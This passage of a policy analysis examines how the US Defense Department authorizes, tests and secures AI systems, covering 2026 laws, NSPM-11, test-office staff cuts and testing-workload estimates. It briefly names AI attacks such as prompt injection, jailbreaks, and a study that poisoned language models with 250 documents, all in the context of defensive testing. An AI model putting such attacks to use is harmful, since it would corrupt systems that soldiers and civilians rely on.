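In September 2025 the Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, announced that the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct would replace the Risk Management Framework (Department of War, 2025). It criticized the old framework for relying on static checklists and manual work. The new one has five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. Automated monitoring begins when a system goes into service, with the aim of keeping it constantly authorized instead of assessing it at a single moment.

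This should help with some failures, such as an intruder replacing the detector's weights overnight, which an automatic hash check can reveal by morning. But when snow falls, the weights, code and settings stay the same, so a security dashboard shows nothing unusual while the detector misses more tanks. To detect that problem, people still have to compare a sample of frames with what was on the ground.

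One of the construct's ten principles is reciprocity, meaning that one organisation reuses another's assessment. This makes sense for the server, whose security hardly depends on its location, but less sense for the detector, because good performance over farmland is weak evidence of good performance over desert.

Public figures on how long authorization takes are vague. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems that orders a single process to cut approval times for tested systems "from months to days or weeks". The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the Department's summary of the memo. "Days or weeks" is a target, and "months" is a description rather than a measured average. Delays of months are a problem for learned systems. If approval takes six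 months and the contractor retrains the detector every two, the approved version will be two or three versions old when it arrives.

Under the same memo, the military services must not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials must also treat delay as a risk and give interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. For a system with a learned detector, the effect of the limit on repeat reviews depends largely on whether retraining counts as a material change.

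### What Congress ordered for 2026

Congress addressed AI security in two sections of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop and implement a security policy for AI across the Department. The policy must cover malicious code in model files, tampering with models, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and supply-chain attacks.

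The list doesn't mention adversarial examples, such as a pattern painted on a truck's roof, which an enemy can use without access to any of the Department's computers. The word "including" means the law could still cover them, but the omission reflects its focus on computer security.

The policy must also address standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Their stated purpose is to protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", so the Department could satisfy the law with thorough hash checks, without requiring systems to be accurate in snow. Section 1512 also required a review of existing practice and a report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify security gaps and assess the risks from AI software that staff use without permission, including foreign models.

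*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary to create a security framework for contractors that covers insider threats, data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The Secretary must then amend the Department's procurement regulations, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow it. As far as possible, the framework should build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Department's existing scheme for checking contractors' security. The Department has meanwhile asked industry for ideas on reforming that scheme.

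The law defines the technology it covers much more broadly than the Department's software instruction of September 2026 does. Its definition includes weights, training data, details of the methods used and the software that evaluates the system, so the contractor that builds the vehicle detector would have to protect the training images as well as the code. But Section 1513 doesn't entitle the army or an auditor to check those images for mislabelled tractors.

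Section 1513 also sets no deadline for finishing the framework, only for a progress update to Congress after 180 days. It gives priority to the most capable AI systems, which don't include a small vehicle detector. The Secretary must weigh the security benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow development. This is sensible in principle, since some controls aren't worth the delay, but the effects of a delay are usually easier to see than the damage from an attack that hasn't happened yet.

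### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, comes closest to requiring evidence that a system works. It binds the whole Department and requires rigorous verification and realistic testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They include homing missiles that lock on after launch.

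According to a Department of Defense summary, the directive requires a weapon to have "demonstrated appropriate performance" and reliability under realistic conditions, so a test plan alone is not enough. But officials decide what performance is appropriate and how much confidence is sufficient, so a test of 30 trucks and a test of 3,000 could both pass.

The Department of Defense directive would probably not apply to the vehicle detector, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. If the detector is on an unarmed drone and only draws boxes for an operator, the directive does not cover it, even if the operator uses the boxes to call in artillery. It would cover the same detector on a missile that guides itself to a chosen tank, although an error in either case could kill the same farm workers.

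Critics have long complained that the directive has no clear definition of its main principle, that people must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Other terms are disputed too, including "autonomous weapons". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting manual that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The manual anticipates systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that future wars may require complete autonomy. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always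 in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true of its current systems even though the manual anticipates more autonomous ones.

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, while wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control". The publication's title is not limited to weapons, so a detector that only advises an operator fits more naturally within it than within the American directive. But "appropriate oversight" is no more precise than "appropriate judgment", since an officer who accepts an alert after four seconds is overseeing the detector in some sense.

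### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) binds the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, though it creates no rights that an outsider could enforce in court. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term:

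- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it.

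Testers could use these definitions only after someone adds numbers. For the detector, "as required" could mean 90 percent recall over farmland by day, and robustness could mean at least 70 percent recall in snow. A learned system cannot literally operate "without failure", so the requirement has to state a tolerable failure rate. Controllability is demanding in practice because monitoring outcomes means finding out what each marked vehicle really was.

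The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again in its public text. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may use it.

Its assurance clause calls for rigorous testing, and for contract terms or other means to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Suppliers must also be unable to make material changes without the government's knowledge and approval. If a buyer doesn't have the weights, its supplier can replace the model without telling anyone, and this requirement would solve much of that problem.

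However, a supplier may still be able to make a change that its contract forbids. If the language model that summarises the detector's log runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can switch it off. To meet the clause literally, the army would need to keep its own copy of the weights on computers it controls and check their hashes. It would also need a quick way to approve repairs, so that a supplier that discovers a new prompt-injection attack doesn't have to wait months to fix it.

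The public text calls for advanced models "without delay" but sets no deadline for putting new models into service. It gives agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes.

### What was due by October 2026

| Duty | Source | Due | Who receives or issues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security policy for the Department | Section 1512 | 16 June | The Secretary of Defense implements it |
| Progress update on contractor security | Section 1513 | 16 June | Congressional defence committees |
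| Report on current AI security | Section 1512 | 31 August | The two armed services committees |
| Update of Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 | 3 September | The Secretary of Defense issues it |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | NSPM-11 | 3 September | A committee on national security systems and the White House budget director issue it |
| Standard test methods | NSPM-11 | 3 October | Two White House officials review them |
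| Baseline security practices | NSPM-11 | 3 October | Four White House officials review them |

The public can't easily tell which of these the government delivered. The two sections of the authorization act don't require it to publish anything. The test methods may be classified, and NSPM-11 requires publication only "where appropriate", after a review with no time limit. The January 2023 version of the directive is still the latest that is easy to find, though an unpublished successor may exist. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described in June how this obscure document had become central to an argument over whether the military had adequate limits on AI. People outside the government can't take much part in that argument if they don't know which version is in force.

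A missing document is therefore weak evidence of a missed deadline. Congress could reduce the uncertainty with little effort by requiring the Department to publish the date it completed each duty, even when the content has to stay secret.

### Who controls a model in the field

The clause about suppliers followed a public dispute between the Department and Anthropic, whose Claude models had reportedly been used for intelligence analysis and operational planning. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, describes how Anthropic asked for two exceptions during contract negotiations. It did not want Claude used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a supply-chain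 risk.

Anthropic argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. Testing cannot settle its other objection, that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

The government's general position, stated most clearly in NSPM-11, is that commanders answer for how they use AI, within the law and the chain of command, and that no company should be able to prevent the use of a system troops rely on. A supplier that can withdraw a model during an operation is a risk even if it never tampers with anything. But the Department has said that its AI doesn't select targets autonomously, which suggests that the first exception would have restricted little or nothing it was doing at the time. The Department could reply that it has to plan for wars in which this may change.

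Anthropic's claim about reliability could at least be tested for a particular weapon, under specified conditions and against a tolerable error rate. The supplier knows how it trained the model and where it tends to fail, while the Department knows the mission and holds the classified images needed for a realistic test. Neither can settle the question alone, and a supplier's refusal or a general's confidence can't replace testing.

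The two sides also need different technical arrangements. If a model runs on the Department's isolated computers, the supplier can't alter it or see whether the Department respects the agreed limits. If it runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may be able to monitor its use, but can also change it or turn it off. An independent inspector with access to the Department's logs could check compliance without giving the supplier any control, but the Department would first have to accept some limits.

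The courts have not fully supported either side. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds. An appeals court upheld another designation, so the Department can still remove Anthropic's products from its systems. By May 2026, xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed to supply AI for classified systems. A refusal by one supplier does less damage when there are several, but each new model needs its own tests.

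### Two readings of the memorandum

The administration says NSPM-11 will remove bureaucracy that kept good tools from soldiers and left the government dependent on single suppliers, while keeping "rigorous oversight". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also describes a decisive change, from governance first to adoption first. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements, which would give its testing clause more force. The firm's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) also warns suppliers about an order to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing.

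The privacy group EPIC is harsher. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (EPIC, 2026), it calls the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and privacy "lip service".

Both readings fit parts of the text. The memorandum orders standard test methods, which the Department's engineers could use for years, and it keeps commanders accountable. But it immediately cancelled the previous administration's memorandum and its attached guidance, and allowed 90 days to write a replacement policy. It also sets the same deadline for faster procurement as for the test methods, so agencies might start buying under the new process before they know how to test what they buy.

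### Which rules demand evidence

If the army wanted to put the vehicle detector on an unarmed drone, the existing rules would require rather little proof that the detector can recognise a tank.

| Rule | Force | Evidence about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Binding | Security controls are in place, and an official has accepted the remaining risk |
| AI tailoring guide | Guidance | Test results belong in the file, with no minimum score |
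| Software instruction of September 2026 | Binding, with exceptions | A list of software components and a checkable build history |
| Section 1512 | Binds the Secretary | Depends on the standards in the Department's policy |
| Section 1513 | Binds contractors once procurement rules change | The contractor protects its weights and data |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding, but only for weapons | Performance in realistic conditions, with no minimum score |
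| NSPM-11 | Binds agencies | Depends on the standard test methods |

Only Directive 3000.09 directly requires proof of performance in realistic conditions, and it doesn't cover this drone. A good project manager will still write a strict requirement into the contract, but someone who wants to field the detector quickly could get every signature without knowing how often it mistakes tractors for tanks.

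General rules probably shouldn't set a single minimum score, because 90 percent recall may be enough for planning a convoy's route but far too low for choosing targets. They could instead require every project to state its own minimum, test against it with enough independent trials and record who accepted the result. People who know the mission would then make the judgement, and investigators could later find out who made it.

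### The bills for 2027

Two bills would narrow the gap. One, a House subcommittee's draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House Armed Services Committee), would require the Department to update its policies on systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. That includes Maven, and the vehicle detector whenever an operator uses it to choose targets. The updated policies would have to cover testing, auditability and rapid revalidation, which could mean a new test after each retraining. The draft would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly.

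The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more specific about weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write the directive's review process into law, so that the Department could no longer weaken it alone. Operators would need a way to intervene, and systems would have to keep records of "target selection data and logic". For a learned detector, the data could be the image, the bounding box and the score. "Logic" is harder to interpret, but the most useful reading would be the detector's exact weights and settings.

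The Senate text would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". That would cover attacks like the painted truck, which Sections 1512 and 1513 don't mention. But the office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and testing against an enemy who adapts takes more work.

The committee wants the Department to "maximize uses" of AI, though it would ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban using AI to monitor, track or target individuals in the United States. These provisions overlap with the two exceptions Anthropic had asked for, but they would come from elected legislators and apply to every supplier.

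Neither text is law. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the wider bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes continuing negotiations over a common text. Negotiators could still drop any of these clauses.

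## Building testing and security capacity inside government

Rules and bills achieve little unless the Department of Defense employs people who can carry them out. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to check how AI systems perform against adaptive enemies, but that office lost most of its civilian posts in 2025.

### What a working practice needs

To test the vehicle detector properly, a government needs testers who can report a bad result without permission from the officers who want the detector in service. It also needs engineers who can rerun the training, and classified computers powerful enough for the job. The test images must be ones the contractor has never seen, taken in places like those where the drone will fly. Testers also need a range where they can drive trucks through smoke and snow. The contract has to give the government the training data,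 the logs and a version of the detector that stays fixed during the test.

These needs can't replace one another. Forty engineers with no right to the training images couldn't find the mislabelled tractors.

### The operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The director reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense, which gives the office unusual independence within the Pentagon.

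On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He justified the cut in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. Within seven days, the office had to notify the civilians who would lose their jobs, and contracting officers had to end contractor support. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, but the order doesn't explain that figure. Members of Congress were still asking for the analysis behind it in August 2026, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

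Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilian employees. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists posts by area. These add up to 89 before the order, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. The office has regained some of its posts, but unevenly. The cyber assessment staff fell from 10 posts to 5, then rose to 9. The land warfare staff, who would probably deal with an army's vehicle detector, fell from 19 to 4, then rose to 5.

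The number of weapons programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. By GAO's count of posts, the office had about three programmes per civilian post before the order and just under four in January 2026. If it had still overseen 265 programmes, the January figure would have been nearly six. GAO notes that several factors led the office to drop programmes, so the staff cuts may not explain all of the reduction. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the campaign group POGO, the office no longer oversees operational tests of the XM7, the Army's first wholly new standard rifle since the M16 family.

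The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the order stopped work by the non-profit contractor that stored it. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office's oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the Department's fast track for prototypes and quick fielding. It also reports that staff warned the armed services could use the fast track to avoid tests the law requires.

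Much of this evidence comes from people whose own office was cut, and GAO's summary doesn't identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught. GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes. But faults are less likely to be found when fewer people are looking for them. The public also has less information, since the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to Senator Warren's office.

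### The Chief Digital and AI Office

The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the Department's work on AI. Its Responsible AI Division helps projects follow the Department's guidance on trustworthy systems, which includes testing and monitoring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The Department had 378 AI uses at the time, a figure from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, or 126 for each member of the division. Three people can't give much help to that many projects, even though the division doesn't have to test them all.

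GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole Department, and some were at an early stage. But a project with no plan to monitor its vehicle detector won't budget for the people needed to check the detector's alerts in the first snow.

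The Department agreed with GAO's recommendation to deal with the staff shortage, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

More staff wouldn't make the division independent. The same chief officer is responsible for getting AI into use and for overseeing whether the Department uses it responsibly. He now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose duties include removing barriers to AI. A tester who wanted to hold back the detector would have to persuade superiors whose job includes speeding up AI adoption. They might well listen, but they would have a conflict of interest.

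Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorization act has the same weakness. It requires a team from several parts of the Department, led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer, to assess AI models. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2026 as the deadline for forming the team and June 2027 for a framework of performance standards, test procedures and security requirements. The team must assess major systems by 2028 and will end by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). Public sources do not make clear whether the Department has formed the team. Suppliers will still be updating their models after 2030, so a permanent office will have to take over the team's work and preferably its engineers.

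### Mystic Depot

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies asked companies to propose a common evaluation harness and a set of government benchmarks for a project called Mystic Depot. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the harness must work on ordinary networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. It must test new models automatically, monitor them, attack them with hostile prompts and simulate a failing network.

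The benchmarks must break each mission into measurable tasks, resist gaming by suppliers and set fair baselines using open models, according to ExecutiveGov. The solicitation also calls for a comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The harness must give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", the journalist Michael Peck reports.

This specification is sensible because it covers several of the problems that make benchmark scores hard to trust, and a common harness would let the Army and Navy compare results directly. For example, testers could run the same test on the headquarters agent before and after an update, with and without an officer checking its summaries.

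Companies had 13 days to respond. I could not easily find a notice of an award, but this is weak evidence that the project has stalled because the agencies may have signed an agreement without publicity. People would still need to write the test tasks, keep them secret and read the results once the harness was finished. If a contractor writes both the harness and the tasks, the government should own both, or it will have to rely on that contractor to update them.

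### Engineers, computers, data and contracts

The Department is short of 24,000 cyber workers out of about 240,000, according to an official quoted in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). Few of those jobs involve testing models, but the testing offices will compete for some of the same people. War on the Rocks reports that a new engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance, and that accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing centre takes 6 to 18 months, or more than two years for classified or complex systems. A team that starts hiring when a model comes out will therefore be far too late to test it.

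Representative data exist, but the armed services find them hard to share. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's paper on how the services buy AI, points out that a Department manual requires test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. This rule should prevent leakage. However, the services label and store images differently, so one service may have to convert another's collection before using it. The services also set their own standards for how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force approves a model that monitors aircraft engines, the Navy doesn't have to consider the Air Force's evidence when it adapts the model for ship turbines.

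A War on the Rocks article reports that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because it didn't obtain the rights in its contracts. The Pentagon also relies on its suppliers' benchmarks, a practice the article calls "rent-a-bench".

Recent rules improve some contract rights. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* explains that suppliers of AI coding tools must now let designated officials audit their use and promise not to train public models on government data. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that new guidance on buying language models lets officials ask how a supplier trained and evaluated its model. The guidance is mainly about political bias, but it also covers factual accuracy. If the headquarters model reported a tank that didn't exist, the Department might be able to demand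 an explanation within 15 business days. But information about training is much less useful than the right to inspect the data, and an explanation doesn't give testers a fixed version of the model.

### The January 2026 strategy

In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The ability to do this is to be a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The order makes a month the standard by which managers will judge delay, though it doesn't require every unit to switch to every new model.

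The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to AI, alongside contracting, hiring and authorizations to operate. It also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that may waive any requirement not written into law. The board can't waive Section 1533 or the legal duties of the operational test office. But Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons isn't a law, so the strategy's wording would apparently let the board waive parts of it.

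Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to show how this works. They include agents for planning battles, and GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial language models to about three million staff. Managers must report each month on how fast the projects deploy their systems. The strategy also calls for measuring use and mission impact, but it sets no minimum accuracy.

### The case for speed and the case for assurance

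Supporters of speed see military AI as a race in which the side that learns faster wins. Commercial models improve every few months, so a soldier with last year's model is at a disadvantage against an enemy with this year's. Troops will discover what a tool is good for by using it, and developers can fix faults within days. Supporters therefore see delay as a danger. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers such as testing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Cameron Stanley, the Chief Digital and AI Officer, called the Department's usual way of doing things "the most risky course of action" (MeriTalk's *DOD’s AI Push Faces Data, Technology, and Policy Barriers*).

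People who put assurance first also want the military to use AI widely. War on the Rocks argues that the removal of many old barriers is long overdue. It also argues that troops bypass tools they don't trust, and that a board can't fix a shortage of engineers by granting waivers. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time after they appear, and wants a standing process for one service to accept a model that another has tested.

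The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how much risk soldiers and civilians should bear for the sake of speed. But they also make different assumptions about facts the Department could check.

The strategy gives no figures for how much better a new model is at a particular military job. Testers could measure this by running the old and new models on the same 300 drone logs. If the new one made only slightly fewer errors, delaying it by a month would make little difference.

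It is also unclear whether users notice mistakes. An officer will quickly complain about a summary that is too long, but can't complain about a tank the model left out unless he learns of it some other way. Exercises with planted errors could settle this. If users caught nearly all of them, the case for learning in the field would be much stronger.

It is also unclear how much of the delay is due to testing. Clearances, accreditation and authorizations can each take longer than the 30 days the strategy allows. Grok and ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil only on 31 August 2026, almost eight months after the strategy (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its Pace-Setting Projects, according to War on the Rocks. Neither delay shows that testing was the cause, and adding a new supplier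 is harder than updating a model already in use. But both delays suggest that the power to waive rules isn't enough to make the Department move quickly.

### How many people one update takes

Whether the Department could test a new model properly within 30 days depends on how much work the testing takes. The estimate below covers one update to the language model in the headquarters agent and assumes that a harness and a sealed test set already exist. The hours are illustrative assumptions, not measurements from a real programme.

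| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Install the model and check the test network | 2 engineers for 2 weeks | 160 |
| Add new cases to the sealed test set | 100 cases, 1 hour each | 100 |
| Mark the summaries | 300 summaries, 2 checkers, 15 minutes each | 150 |
| Settle disagreements between checkers | 30 summaries, half an hour each | 15 |
| Attack the agent, for instance with hidden instructions | 2 people for 2 weeks | 160 |
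| Hold a trial with staff officers | 12 officers for 1 day, 2 testers for 3 days | 144 |
| Analyse the results and write the report | 1 analyst for 2 weeks | 80 |
| Total | | 809 |

Testing the update within a month takes the equivalent of about six full-time people, if each has 130 working hours a month after leave, training and meetings. Halving or doubling the time for every task would change this to about three or twelve people. A perfect automatic grader would save only the 165 hours spent marking and settling disagreements, about a fifth of the total.

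With six updates a year, this one use needs 3.1 full-time people on average. Fifty such uses would need about 156 people if each had its own team. Much of the work is common to every use of the same model, however. Suppose there are eight suppliers, the number War on the Rocks gives for the Pentagon's most secret networks, and one shared team does the installation and attacks once per update:

shared work: 8 × 6 × 320 = 15,360 hours

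separate work: 50 × 6 × 489 = 146,700 hours

At 1,560 hours per person per year, that comes to about 104 people, a third fewer. The actual reduction would be smaller, because some attacks depend on which tools a particular agent has. Even 104 people would be more than twice the number of civilian posts in the operational test office, but only about one for every 2,300 people in the Department's cyber workforce.

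On these assumptions, a thorough test fits within the 30-day limit if the staff are cleared, the computers are accredited and the test set is ready before the model comes out. The Department could then move quickly and still have test evidence for such uses, at a fairly modest cost. It couldn't do this for a use that requires a month of test flights in winter.

### Civilian bodies that could share the work

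Some of the shared work could go to civilian agencies. NIST, which published the classification of attacks on machine learning, announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. It will offer "exclusive data" for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), which should make it harder for models to score well by repeating memorised answers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, also tests commercial models for security risks under voluntary agreements with developers.

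The Energy Department's Mjölnir testbed is closer to what a military buyer needs. Users upload a model, attack it and measure how easily an attacker can manipulate it or extract information, so they can compare models under the same conditions. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* lists power companies, grid operators, suppliers and laboratories among the intended users. The Energy Department developed Mjölnir with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs nuclear weapons and is accustomed to classified work. But Mjölnir is for the energy sector, and an army would need its own copy on a classified network.

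Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release and took part in the study in which researchers poisoned language models with 250 documents. The institute is unlikely to receive secret American target images, but it can share methods, software and findings about models that both countries use.

All these bodies could test a base model for weaknesses such as prompt injection, but none could easily judge whether the headquarters agent describes a retreat correctly, since that requires secret logs and officers who know the mission. American intelligence agencies could help more with secret work. Another section of the 2026 act requires them to set their own testing standards for common AI uses, as Lawfare explains, and they are already partners in Mystic Depot.

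### One laboratory, many teams or shared services

The Department could organise its testers in three main ways.

| Design | Independence | Speed | Access to secret data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central laboratory | High if it reports outside the offices that field the systems | Slow when many updates arrive together | Good, but every programme has to send its data |
| Teams inside programmes | Low, because the programme manager controls their careers | Fast, because they know the system | Best for their own programme, poor for others |
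| Shared harness, computers and test staff | Depends on who sets the pass mark and sees the results | Fast once it is running | Requires a separate installation at each level of secrecy |

In a central laboratory, a few dozen scarce experts could work together and resist pressure to rush. But if eight suppliers released models in the same month, programmes would have to queue, and they would soon complain to the Barrier Removal Board. Teams inside programmes avoid the queue and are the most likely to notice changes such as new camera firmware, but they are also the most likely to be pressured to pass a system that their own manager has promised by a set date.

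It would probably work best to have both programme teams testing every update on a shared harness and a small independent office holding the sealed test sets and repeating some of the tests. With 300 updates a year, the office could repeat 30, chosen at random after the teams had submitted their results. If one result in ten was seriously wrong, the office would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. On the estimate above, this would take about 16 people. An office the size of the operational test office could do it, but only by neglecting some of its weapons programmes.

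This arrangement depends on the independent office surviving after it first issues an unwelcome report. Section 904 of the 2026 act already requires the Secretary to request enough money for the operational test office to carry out its legal duties, but the Secretary decides how much is enough. GAO asks whether the director has enough authority over staffing and whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programmes. Congress could also set a minimum number of posts in law, which outsiders could check much more easily than whether a budget is sufficient.

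## Building the practice outside government

Even if a law guaranteed the test office a number of posts, the office would still need to find engineers to fill them. Universities, research centres and companies can train people, publish methods for others to criticise, and compare rival suppliers. They can also find faults that nobody in a ministry thought to look for, since the office's engineers could not foresee every way a model might fail.

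### Courses, comparisons and shared catalogues

Kästner and Kang pointed out that software engineers know how to build robust systems from unreliable components, and they designed a university course around such skills. It teaches students who already know machine learning how to deal with changing data, write requirements and keep a system running. All the material is public, so other universities can teach the course without having to develop their own.

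University laboratories can also compare suppliers without a product of their own to sell. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on how much they disclose. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how site owners can opt out. The point does not depend on what the program collects, so a high score is evidence that a developer is open, but not that its data is good.

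*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' accounts of their chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. The developers sometimes reported the same benchmark differently. A buyer could hardly have used these reports to choose between the models, although a thinly reported test may still be sound.

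Federally funded research centres are non-profit organisations that work mainly for the government and employ people with security clearances. One of them, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. MITRE runs several others and maintains CVE, a catalogue that gives each publicly known flaw a number. Security teams use these numbers to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes methods of attacking machine-learning systems, but buyers can't use it to look up which products are vulnerable to them.

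Standards bodies let many companies use a method in the same way, and their standards can change what publishers do. After an OpenSSF working group agreed on a format for signing models, NVIDIA and Google's Kaggle adopted it.

### Developers and contractors

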